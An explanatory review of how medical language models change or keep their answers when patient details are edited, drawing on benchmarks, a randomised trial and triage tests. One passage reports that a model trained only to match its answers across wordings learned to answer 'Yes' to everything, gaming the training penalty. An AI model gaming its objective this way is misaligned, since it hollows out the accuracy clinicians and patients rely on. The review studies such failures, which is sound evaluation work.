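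The questions were hard for these models. The four in the table got 30% to 35% right with the original prompt, while random guessing would get 20%. Accuracy also changed by less than 5 points when the researchers switched computers, although 25% to 55% of the answers changed. D'Amario and colleagues did not test any general-purpose models, so we can't tell from these results whether medical training made the answers less stable.

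### A claim that a medical model is the most robust

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, compared general-purpose and medical models and concluded that the medical model BioLlama3 was the most robust. The test used 100 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The other models tested were the general-purpose GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 and two older medical models, BioBERT and ClinicalBERT.

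The published scores do not support the conclusion. After changes to sentence structure, BioLlama3 had the largest drop of the five models on three of the four measures, although an older medical model's drop was almost as large each time. On one measure of similarity to the correct answer, BioLlama3's score fell by 8.0 points (from 93.2 to 85.2), while Llama 3's fell by 2.8. BioLlama3 had the highest score on some measures before and after the edits, but that does not show that the edits affected it less.

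Two of the four measures score how similar the reply is to the correct answer, one counts valid replies, and one checks whether those replies follow the instructions. None of them is a flip rate. Alkaeed acknowledges that similarity scores can miss differences in negation, timing or the stage of a disease.

The study also compared Llama 2 with BioLlama2-7B while replacing more and more words, and the medical model's answers stayed more similar to the correct ones. This comparison is closer to a matched one, but it has the same problem with similarity scores.

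### Size, instructions and answer formats

Size may explain differences between unmatched models, but not between models with the same number of parameters. In Alkaeed and colleagues' study, smaller models generally changed their answers more often, with some exceptions. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, found that the smallest of five models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, was the most consistent across five prompt styles, but also the least accurate of the four general-purpose models on all three question sets.

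Poor instruction-following explains some of the worst results. Hariprasad tested Meditron-7B, which had extra training on medical papers and guidelines but not the usual training on requests and suitable replies that teaches a model to follow instructions. It gave no valid answer in 22.8% of its responses on MedQA and 99.0% on PubMedQA, where the only permitted answers were "yes", "no" and "maybe".

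Most of Meditron-7B's invalid responses on MedQA probably came from a single style of prompt. The model got 4.0% of questions right in their original form, but between 26.5% and 30.5% in each of the other four styles. If nearly all its responses to the original prompts were invalid and few of the others were, about a fifth of its responses would be invalid overall, which is close to the observed rate. Its answers therefore appeared to depend on the wording partly because one wording left it unable to answer in the required format. Hariprasad also stopped every reply after 10 tokens, so a model that began with an explanation could be cut off before it gave an answer.

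Meditron-7B's developers never gave it instruction training, so medical training did not cause it to lose the ability to follow instructions. Medical training may, however, explain why MediChat-LLaMA3 8B got only 59% of DiagnosisQA questions right, compared with 80% for Llama 3.1 8B. Alkaeed and colleagues suggest that the training may have overwritten some of the model's earlier reasoning ability.

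The test could not show whether medical training weakens instruction-following, because it took the most probable option letter as the answer, so every model always gave a valid one. Two models that look equally stable in this test could behave very differently in a conversation, where one might ignore the question or never reach a recommendation.

Training on a narrow range of formats could also make a model depend on the layout of a question. The effect of removing option letters in D'Amario and colleagues' study fits this explanation, as does an experiment on MedGemma 4B and 27B in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026). In that experiment, shuffling the answer options changed 59.1% of predictions and lowered accuracy by up to 27.4 percentage points. For comparison, a model that always chose the same letter would change its answer 75% of the time if four options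 were shuffled at random.

MedGemma was the most stable model when Purkayastha and colleagues added demographic details, and it lost the least accuracy in *Sense and Sensitivity*, though it also started with the lowest accuracy. But it was unstable when the options were shuffled, so a hospital can't assume that a model unaffected by irrelevant demographic details will also be unaffected by the order of the options.

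The order of options also affects general-purpose models, so these results don't prove that medical training is the cause. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026), a study of models that interpret medical images, reports that reversing the options could change performance by up to 20 points. It also found that medical training did not solve the problem and could make it worse. Vishwanath and colleagues likewise report that medical training did not prevent the distracting sentences in MedDistractQA from affecting models.

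The missing comparison would be easy to make for MedGemma because general Gemma models of the same size exist. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared the two families on questions about patients' records and found similar accuracy. Testing both repeatedly on the same questions with the answer options shuffled would show whether MedGemma's sensitivity to option order came from its medical training or was already present in Gemma.

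## Answers that stay the same when they should change

A program that tells every patient to see a doctor passes every invariance test, but it gives the same advice to a patient with crushing chest pain who needs an ambulance. OpenBioLLM's low flip rate after changes to vital signs raised the suspicion that it, too, might be keeping answers that should change. Testers therefore need to count answers that should have changed but didn't, as well as flips.

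### Two error rates

An edit can be relevant or irrelevant, and the answer can change or stay the same. The table shows the four outcomes for an invented model.

| | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant edit (200 pairs) | 24 (error) | 176 |
| Relevant edit (20 pairs) | 12 | 8 (error) |

The flip rate on irrelevant edits is 24/200 = 12%. The missed-change rate, the share of relevant edits after which the answer stays the same, is 8/20 = 40%. The program that always says "see a doctor" has a flip rate of 0% and a missed-change rate of 100%.

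Combining the errors into one rate would hide this. The model makes 32 errors in 220 pairs (15%) and the program makes 20 (9%), so the useless program looks better just because the test contains few relevant edits. Testers should report the two rates separately, with the number of pairs used to calculate each.

Testers who also want a single score can subtract the rate of change after irrelevant edits from the rate after relevant ones. The invented model changes its answer after 60% of relevant edits and 12% of irrelevant ones, so it scores 48 points. A program that never changes its answer scores 0, and so does one that tosses a coin between two answers, because it changes its answer 50% of the time after both kinds of edit. The score doesn't measure whether the new answer is right, so testers need to count that too.

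*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) uses a score of this kind for medical images. Software erased a lesion, such as a polyp, from each image. In a control version, it erased a patch of the same shape away from the lesion. The models then answered questions such as "Is there a polyp?" The score is the share of erased lesions that a model no longer reports, minus the share of lesions that it fails to report in the control images.

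Nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, still reported 41% to 62% of the erased lesions. They scored between 0.27 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect. But two trainee physicians also saw a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images, so the software may often have left signs of disease behind. The physicians' readings supported the erasures only for colonoscopy, where the leading models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

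A developer can also lower one error rate by raising the other. Suppose a model reports a lesion in 50% of erased images and 85% of control images. If the developer makes it answer "absent" more readily, those figures might fall to 40% and 75%. The model now reports fewer erased lesions but misses more real ones, and the gap is still 35 points. Gurram tried 12 changes to a model's training or design and 270 rules for turning its output into a decision. Every apparent improvement came from this kind of shift, and none made the model better at telling erased lesions from real ones.

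Fairness researchers use a similar pair of scores. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) reports one score for recognising when it is justified to treat two groups differently, and another for judging when a person's group should affect the answer at all.

### Drug warnings that should be withdrawn

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models change their advice about medicines when one fact about the patient changes. The researchers collected prescribing rules from sources such as the Beers Criteria, an American list of drugs that are risky for older people. A language model helped draft each rule in a standard form, and the researchers checked each draft by hand against the source. Scripts then turned the rules into multiple-choice questions, which experts reviewed.

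The resulting test, MedPIC-Bench, has 467 questions. In 284 of them, the model only has to apply a rule to a fixed case. The other 183 are counterfactual questions, which change a fact that determines whether a rule applies. They include 89 linked pairs, and the models received the two versions of each pair separately.

Under one rule, older adults need a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol if their creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 ml per minute. A question describes a 73-year-old man with a clearance of 52 and asks which of four painkillers requires a lower dose because of his kidneys. The right answer is "None of the above". If his clearance were 25, the right answer would be tramadol.

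All 28 models did worse on the counterfactual questions, and average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 45.1%. Some of that drop may be because the two sets contain different questions. A better comparison is between cases where the changed fact makes a warning necessary and cases where it makes one unnecessary. The models were right 57.7% of the time when they had to add a warning but only 37.1% of the time when they had to withdraw one.

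This was true of 25 of the 28 models. Two of the exceptions were small medical models that did badly on both tasks. The third was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model in the study, which was right on 74.6% of the added warnings and 77.9% of the withdrawn ones. On average, the models got both halves of a linked pair right 20.0% of the time, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 48.3% of the time.

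When the models wrongly kept a warning, 85.6% of their explanations still mentioned the changed fact. For the man with back pain, Lingshu-32B correctly wrote that none of the painkillers required a lower dose, but then added a general remark about tramadol building up in patients with kidney problems and chose tramadol.

The question format may explain part of the difference between adding and withdrawing warnings. Withdrawing a warning often means choosing "None of the above", but asking which drug requires a lower dose implies that one of them does. A model could therefore fail because it is biased against that option, even if it can apply the rule. Asking "Does this patient need a lower dose of tramadol?" in both versions would remove this problem.

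Accuracy also depended on the kind of patient information the researchers changed. The table gives the average accuracy of all 28 models on the counterfactual questions.

| Information that determines whether the rule applies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 84.5% |
| Kidney function or dose threshold | 51.5% |
| Age threshold | 46.8% |
| Another drug the patient takes | 39.1% |
| Combination of clinical details | 37.7% |
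| Another medical condition | 30.0% |

Hou and colleagues suggest that pregnancy is easy for models because it is stated outright and points to a familiar list of drugs to avoid. The other rules more often require a model to limit a general warning to certain patients. Neurology and cardiology were the hardest departments, where even the proprietary models averaged only 40.7% and 42.9%, compared with 96.4% in obstetrics and gynaecology.

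The result for age matters most for invariance tests. The Beers Criteria apply from the age of 65, so changing a patient's age from 64 to 67 can trigger a warning. LLMSenEval had too few cases of this kind to test whether models respond correctly. The models in MedPIC-Bench often failed to apply age limits correctly, with an average accuracy of 46.8%.

### Whether medical training helped

On the counterfactual questions, the medical models averaged 38.3%, the general ones 45.5% and the proprietary ones 56.2%. Yet Hou and colleagues write that medical specialisation improves performance. They base this on a single comparison, in which the medical model MedGemma 27B scored 51.4% and the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B scored 33.3%.

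The averages are consistent with the claim because they mix models of different sizes. Seven of the 12 medical models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, compared with one of the nine general models. Among models with at least 27 billion parameters, the gap shrinks by more than half, with medical models averaging 46.2% and general models 49.5%.

The study's results allow two more comparisons of this kind, because the 8B and 70B versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 are built on Llama 3.1 models of the same sizes. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the general model and the second is for the medical one.

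| Pair | All counterfactual questions | Adding a warning | Withdrawing a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B | 33.3% → 51.4% | 53.5% → 76.1% | 10.3% → 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 33.3% → 35.5% | 54.9% → 49.3% | 10.3% → 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | 47.0% → 42.1% | 63.4% → 63.4% | 32.4% → 23.5% |

The overall differences in the two Llama pairs are four and nine questions out of 183, which could easily be due to chance. Medical training therefore clearly helped in one of the three pairs, which is too little evidence to claim that specialisation generally improves performance.

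Even for MedGemma, the gap between the scores for adding and withdrawing a warning stayed at about 43 points, because both scores rose by about 22 points. MedGemma was the best of the 28 models at adding warnings, but it was wrong about two times in three when it had to withdraw one.

### Keeping the original diagnosis

Models also keep a diagnosis after the evidence for it has changed. *MedEinst* pairs each original case with an edited version in which a few key findings point to a different disease. Its main measure, the bias trap rate, is how often a model that diagnosed the original correctly gives the same diagnosis for the edited version.

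GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly. In the pairs where it did, it kept the old diagnosis 51.9% of the time and gave the correct new one 29% of the time. In the remaining 19%, it switched to a third diagnosis that was also wrong. Counting every change as a success would overstate how well GPT-5 used the new evidence. MedGemma 27B kept the old diagnosis 53.9% of the time.

The bias trap rate can also mislead when reported alone. Lingshu-7B had one of the lowest rates, at 36.7%, but it got both versions right in only 3.2% of pairs, compared with 15.8% for GPT-5. It kept fewer old diagnoses mainly because it often switched to another wrong answer.

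The researchers deliberately chose difficult original cases, in which the source dataset gave the two competing diseases probabilities that differed by less than 0.5%. The rates therefore don't estimate how often models would miss a changed finding in ordinary patients. But when two diagnoses are so evenly matched, a few key findings should be enough to decide between them.

GPT-5 ignored the key finding in over a third of its errors. In the medication study, by contrast, most wrong answers came with an explanation that mentioned the changed fact. Asking a model to list the relevant facts before it answers might help with the first kind of error but would do little about the second.

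### Stable but wrong

A model can also give the same wrong answer however the question is worded. Hariprasad measured how often this happens in small open models, using 200 questions from each of three medical question sets and five prompt styles: original, formal, simplified, role-play with the model as a doctor, and direct. The consistency score is the share of the five answers that match the most common one, so A, B, B, B, A scores 3/5 = 0.6.

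The table shows the results on MedQA for the four models with instruction training.

| Model | Consistency | Same answer in all five styles | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.888 | 63.5% | 40.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.800 | 41.0% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.776 | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.698 | 19.5% | 48.0% |

Gemma 2 gave the same answer in all five styles on 127 of the 200 questions, and was right on 50 of those (39%). On the other 73 questions, its most common answer was right 30 times (41%). A doctor who reworded a question to check Gemma 2's answer, and got the same reply each time, would therefore have had no more reason to trust it.

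Hariprasad concludes that consistency and accuracy are largely independent. Across the 12 combinations of these four models and three question sets, the correlation between the two is about −0.5, but only −0.1 without Gemma 2. Four small models are too few to establish a general rule. In Purkayastha and colleagues' comparison, which included larger models, the more accurate models generally changed their answers less often. Consistency may therefore increase with accuracy when models differ greatly in ability, but be a poor way to identify the best of several weak models.

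*Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including the same small Gemma model. It varied the model's stated gender rather than the patient's, for example by telling the model that it was a female doctor. Each model diagnosed 117 cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using written descriptions of the images, and answered as a woman, as a man and with no stated gender.

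Gemma was consistent in over 95% of cases, although its accuracy was only 47.8%. GPT-4.1 was about as consistent (97.4%), with an accuracy of 94.3%. But Liu and colleagues counted a case as consistent if all three answers were right or all three were wrong, even if the wrong answers were three different diagnoses, so Gemma may have changed its diagnosis more often than the result suggests.

This measure also favours accurate models. If a model's three answers were independent and each was right with probability 0.943, all three would be right or all three wrong this often:

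0.943³ + 0.057³ ≈ 84%

For Gemma, the same calculation gives 0.478³ + 0.522³ ≈ 25%. Its 95% is far above chance, so it failed on almost the same cases whichever gender the researchers assigned to it.

The models were less consistent when the researchers asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same reply under all three assigned genders in only 59% of cases, and it labeled the patient's gender relevant more often when playing a man. When GPT-4.1 was assigned no gender, it labeled the patient's gender necessary for the diagnosis in 40% of infectious disease cases but relevant in only 20%, which is illogical because anything necessary must also be relevant. A tester therefore can't rely on a model's statements about which details matter.

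### Whether training for stability makes a model less responsive

A developer could train a model to give the same answer to both versions of a case. The model might then learn to ignore the edited detail even in cases where it matters.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report an extreme case in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They trained MedGemma 4B to answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays consistently when the wording changed. The first version of their training penalised only the difference between the answer probabilities for two wordings of a question. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, which reduced that difference to almost nothing, and its accuracy fell to chance.

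They then added a penalty for wrong answers:

−ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the correct answer under the two wordings. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 90% both times gets a penalty of 0.21, while one that gives it 1% both times gets 9.2, so a model can no longer avoid a penalty by always saying "Yes". With both penalties, flips fell from 23 to 7 on 158 test questions (from 14.6% to 4.4%), while correct answers fell slightly, from 133 to 130. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

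This suggests that a model can become more stable without becoming less accurate, but the result may depend on how much of the model the training changes. A larger comparison in *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) included a version of MedGemma 4B with all 34 layers adjusted. This version's flip rate on American X-rays was about half the original model's (3.3% against 6.7%), but its accuracy on Spanish X-rays was 40.0%, compared with 59.0% for the original and 82.1% for a version with only five layers adjusted.

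Sadanandan and Behzadan also checked whether stable models were using the X-rays, by replacing each one with a plain grey image. MedGemma 27B had the lowest flip rate of the three models in this test (9.4%), but it gave the same answer without the X-ray 85.0% of the time. MedGemma 4B flipped more often (18.2%) and gave the same answer without the X-ray 66.4% of the time. Some of MedGemma 27B's stability may therefore come from answering without using the image.

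The evidence for a general trade-off is weaker. The third model, CheXagent, flipped most often (28.1%) but kept more of its answers without the X-ray than MedGemma 4B did. Suppressing one internal feature of MedGemma 4B improved both its stability and its use of the evidence. Its flip rate fell by 31% and it relied less on the wording alone, though its accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

Telling a model to be unbiased can make it overlook differences that should change its answer. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) tested general-purpose models on questions in which some differences between groups are real or justify different treatment. Models prompted to be unbiased were worse at recognising these differences in nearly every test, and some answers went from right to wrong. The questions weren't specifically medical, but a similar prompt might lead a model to ignore a patient's sex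 when prescribing a drug that causes birth defects.

Whether invariance is harmful depends on what the model learns to ignore. *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) trained a clinical prediction model to ignore differences in how hospitals work and record data. Its predictions improved at other hospitals and got no worse on data like its training data. These differences give little information about a patient's illness, so ignoring them is usually safe. But age matters in some decisions and not in others, so a model has to learn when to use it.

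Training on both kinds of edit could teach a model that distinction. Gurram trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with the lesion erased and on control images with healthy tissue erased. The model reported only 9.6% of erased lesions and scored 0.758, well above the leading models. After an unfamiliar kind of edit, it denied a real lesion 43% of the time when trained without the control images and 16% to 23% of the time when trained with them.

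But MedScope-4B found none of the 48 collapsed lungs in a set of X-rays from another source. Gurram traces this to the first stage of training, which included only four images of collapsed lungs, and to a later stage that made the model less likely to report any finding. After retraining with more examples, the model found 53 of 100 collapsed lungs in new patients. A model can therefore score well on average on both kinds of edit and still miss every case of one condition.

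None of these studies trained a model to ignore irrelevant differences in age and then tested it on decisions where age matters. A developer could train a model to give the same advice about the sprained ankle at 34 and at 37, then change a pneumonia patient's age from 64 to 65 in cases where the extra point for age changes the recommended care. If the missed-change rate rises after training, the training has made the model's answers more stable by making them too insensitive to age.

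## What unstable answers mean for patients and for oversight

An unstable answer harms a patient who gets the worse version and acts on it before anyone corrects it. If the man with the twisted ankle has broken a bone and the model tells him to rest at home, he may walk on the fracture for a week. If he has only a sprain and the model sends him to the emergency department, he loses an afternoon and may have an X-ray he doesn't need, while other patients wait longer.

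People act on such advice. Qazinform's *Before asking AI about your symptoms, read this guide* cites a King's College London survey in which 15% of adults in the UK had asked AI about their health instead of going to a doctor or other service. Of those who had consulted a chatbot, 21% said a reply had put them off seeking professional help. These figures don't show how often the advice was wrong, or whether wording the question differently would have changed it.

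In some recent tests, unnecessary care was a more common error than missed care. A Russian news report, *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026), describes a study in which Ben-Gurion University and the Israeli health organisation Clalit tested six commercial models. The researchers based 225 scenarios on advice from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against needless medical procedures, and matched each case that needed no intervention with a similar one that did. For example, a young man whose back hurts after lifting furniture needs no scan, but a woman who has had breast cancer and now has back pain at night may need one. The models recommended unnecessary care in 5.4% of cases and withheld necessary care in 0.6%. Unnecessary tests can also do harm, for instance when a scan finds a harmless lump and leads to a biopsy.

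Some flips are harmless. Much of the unnecessary testing in that study involved thyroid ultrasound, and two American medical bodies disagree about how to investigate thyroid nodules smaller than 1 cm. A model that recommends a scan for one such patient but not for the next may be following a respectable guideline both times. A model also does no harm by suggesting paracetamol for one mild sprain and an anti-inflammatory gel for another, if both treatments are safe for both patients. But such flips make care unequal if they consistently favour one group.

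### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues studied what happens when people use a model's advice to make a decision. Their randomised trial had 1,298 participants in the UK. Each read one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might be responsible. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

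The clearest evidence about stability comes from a single pair of conversations. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was told, correctly, to seek emergency care. CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article, says both had started from the same facts: a bad headache, sensitivity to light and a stiff neck.

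This pair shows how serious a flip can be but not how often flips happen, and Bean and colleagues call it an extreme case. Two people wrote the messages in their own words, so the pair is also not a clean invariance test. A small difference between the messages might have been medically relevant, since a headache that reaches full strength within seconds suggests bleeding more strongly than one that builds over a day. Random sampling could also have produced the different answers.

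In the trial's main results, models given the full scenarios named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

Much of that gap came from communication. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but participants often did not include it in their final answer. Some flips will therefore never affect what a patient does. But patients who have trouble picking out the right suggestion from a list may have just as much trouble rejecting a wrong one.

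The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing the patient. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either in all ten conversations or in none. Real participants varied more, so testers who rely on simulated patients could underestimate how much advice depends on how people describe their symptoms.

All three models date from 2024 or earlier. According to CNA Lifestyle, OpenAI says it has since phased out the version in the trial and that current ChatGPT models answer health questions much better.

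### The ChatGPT Health test

A later experiment comes closer to an invariance test. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The next month, Ashwin Ramaswamy and others at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of its triage advice in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, three physicians set the correct urgency for 60 scenarios, and the researchers presented each scenario in 16 versions, for 960 answers in total. The versions used different combinations of the patient's race and gender, barriers to care such as having no transport, and remarks that played down the symptoms.

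The results on stability were mixed. Dennstädt, in *ChatGPT Health*, an article for the German news site heise, reports that race and gender had no statistically significant effect on the recommendations. But in borderline cases, mentioning that friends weren't worried about the symptoms multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7. If 10% of patients would have received the less urgent advice without the remark, this is the share who would receive it with the remark:

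0.1/0.9 × 11.7 = 1.3, and 1.3/2.3 ≈ 57%

A friend who has seen the patient might know something useful, but hardly enough to justify a shift of that size. However, the physicians accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency for 24 of the 60 scenarios, so some of these changes may have been between two acceptable answers.

The most widely reported result was about accuracy. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the released data and found that this figure represents 33 of 64 answers to only four vignettes. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. One vignette in each pair includes test results, and the other gives only symptoms and medical history.

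Their counts also make it possible to compare each vignette's reference version with its 15 variations.

| Vignette | Advice for the reference version | Variations sent to the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | Emergency department | 0 of 15 |
| Asthma, with test results | Doctor within 24–48 hours | 3 of 15 |
| Ketoacidosis, both vignettes | Emergency department | 25 of 30 |

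The advice for a variation differed from the advice for its reference version in 23 of 60 comparisons (38%). But 15 of those 23 differences depend on one answer, the emergency recommendation for the reference version of the first asthma vignette. The model answered each version only once, so that recommendation could have been a lucky exception. If the model had advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, as it did for the other 15 versions, the rate would have been 8 in 60 (13%).

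Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested all 16 versions of each symptoms-only vignette on two models, but not on ChatGPT Health. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus did so for 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 versions of the ketoacidosis case, and its answers varied most when the text included a friend's reassurance. Some models are therefore much more sensitive to these details than others.

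The 51.6% figure is less secure. Given the original instructions, six other models recommended too little urgency in 17% of their answers to the reference versions of the four emergencies. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as patients' messages and let the models reply freely, but was 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter. Many of the free replies told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a home test was abnormal. The scoring scale had no category for this advice, so it counted as "within 24–48 hours". The physician who checked the scoring also doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department.

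ChatGPT Health also failed to consistently show its banner with crisis hotlines to people with suicidal thoughts. Dennstädt reports that the banner appeared reliably for vague statements but usually not when a patient described a specific plan and also gave normal laboratory results. Normal results don't make a suicide plan less dangerous, so if they suppressed the banner, this was a failure of invariance with potentially fatal consequences. If the plan itself suppressed it, the model failed a directional test instead.

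### Doctors vary too

Defenders of these models can reply that patients already get inconsistent advice from doctors. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. It uses a 2017 survey in which 137 primary care physicians rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to discuss each of about a dozen preventive services with two invented patients. Seven models answered the same survey, each playing 137 physicians of varying age, sex and experience. The table shows the median standard deviation of the ratings, so a lower number means closer agreement.

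| Patient and time available | Physicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 50, 40-minute visit | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Woman of 50, 5 minutes for prevention | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Man of 45, 40-minute visit | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Man of 45, 5 minutes for prevention | 1.33 | 0.53 |

Two ratings typically differ by about √2 times the standard deviation. For the woman's short visit, that would be 2.0 points between two physicians and 0.8 points between two answers from the same model.

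But the study compares 137 different people with one model playing 137 roles. Physicians' answers vary both because doctors disagree with each other and because each doctor is somewhat inconsistent, and the survey can't separate the two. For example, one doctor may always discuss diet and another never, though neither would change their answer if the patient were three years older. To compare doctors with models on an invariance test, researchers would have to show the same doctor both versions of a case, far enough apart that the doctor had forgotten the first. In Gourabathina and colleagues' comparison with practising physicians, no physician saw two versions of the same case either.

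The distinction matters for oversight because colleagues can notice and correct a doctor's habit of ordering too many scans, while a model that orders a scan only after certain phrasings is harder to detect. It matters less to the patient. Which doctor is on duty has as little to do with an illness as the wording of a message, and it can affect treatment just as much. If a model's advice varied less overall than advice from different doctors, patients could receive more equal care from it.

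Care can become more equal without improving. Avnat and colleagues examined lifestyle services, such as advice on diet and exercise, which divided physicians when visits were short. Physicians rated these services as likely topics 38% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the models. The models agreed with each other more closely partly because they all tended to leave these services out, although several still chose services with a higher average benefit than those the physicians chose.

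Psychiatric triage shows a similar contrast. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), clinicians chose one of four levels of urgency for 112 vignettes, and two clinicians agreed on average 63.1% of the time. The chatbots gave almost identical answers when the same message was run three times, with a reliability of 0.971 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they recommended too little urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials, and in 763 of their 786 errors they recommended too much. Repeating the same message also doesn't test how the answers would change after an irrelevant edit.

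A single model also advises far more people than any doctor. According to Mount Sinai, OpenAI reported about 40 million daily users within weeks of launching ChatGPT Health. If 1% of them asked how urgently they needed care, and an irrelevant detail made the answer wrong for 1% of those, 4,000 people a day would get wrong advice.

### Why one good answer proves little

If a model gives different answers to equivalent messages, a successful check covers only the message that the tester sent, and the result can't be assumed to hold for other patients with the same problem. Anyone who had tried only the reference version of the symptoms-only asthma case on ChatGPT Health would have seen it recommend emergency care, and would not have known that all 15 variations received less urgent advice.

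A short calculation shows how many checks a tester needs. If a share *f* of the messages that patients might send would get a wrong answer, then *n* randomly chosen checks all succeed with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that *n* successes leave plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After one success, the tester can rule out only failure rates above 95%. Ten successes lower that limit to 26%, and about 300 lower it to 1%. The checks also have to resemble the messages patients send, and each kind of case that matters requires a separate series.

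Someone who reads a single answer can't tell from it whether another phrasing would have changed the advice. The model's stated confidence doesn't help much. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' test, 95.6% of the confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

Harm is also difficult to investigate afterwards. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* describes a paper in *Nature Health* that warns that bad advice from chatbots often leaves no trace for doctors or regulators. In one example, a 60-year-old man asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalised with hallucinations and paranoia. His doctors could not see what the chatbot had told him. The paper recommends that companies give users access to their chat histories and build systems that flag harmful advice.

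A saved conversation would show what the model said but not whether the answer was unstable. To find out, an investigator would have to send the same message and several variations of it to the same version of the model, which may no longer be available. When Weilnhammer and colleagues tried to repeat some failed trials less than five months later, they could not repeat six of them because the service they used no longer offered Grok-3 or Grok-4.

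### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to run the model several times and use the majority answer. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' experiment, a vote of five runs reduced run-to-run disagreement by more than a third but took five times as much computation. When there are two options, voting makes the model's more frequent answer even more frequent, whether or not it is correct. A majority of five is right 99% of the time if each run is right 90% of the time, but 32% of the time if each run is right 40% of the time.

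Voting can even increase the effect of an irrelevant edit. Suppose that changing the age from 34 to 37 lowers the probability of "rest at home" from 0.6 to 0.4. With five runs, the probability that the majority recommends rest falls from 0.683 to 0.317. The flip rates are then:

One run of each version: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

Majority of five: 0.683 × 0.683 + 0.317 × 0.317 ≈ 57%

Taking a majority vote over repeated answers to the same message reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove the model's reaction to the patient's age. A better method is to vote across versions of the message that differ only in irrelevant details, and to send the case to a clinician if the answers disagree. But someone then has to decide which details are irrelevant for each patient, and the method won't catch a mistake that the model makes in every version.

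Removing demographic details before a case reaches the model takes almost no computing. It keeps a stated race or sex from affecting the answer, but other clues remain in the text, and deleting the patient's age removes information that some decisions require. It would also have done little to stabilize ChatGPT Health's advice, which a friend's remark changed far more clearly than race or gender did.

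Training for consistency changes the model and adds no computation to each answer. In the chest X-ray experiments, it reduced flips with little loss of accuracy. But a developer has to test the model again on edits that should change the answer, in case it has learned to give everyone the same answer.

Human review can catch a wrong recommendation if the reviewer knows the case well, but it takes clinicians' time and doesn't always improve decisions. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which language models improved physicians' diagnoses only slightly. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it. Reviewers could at least detect instability if the software showed them the answers to several variations of the case.

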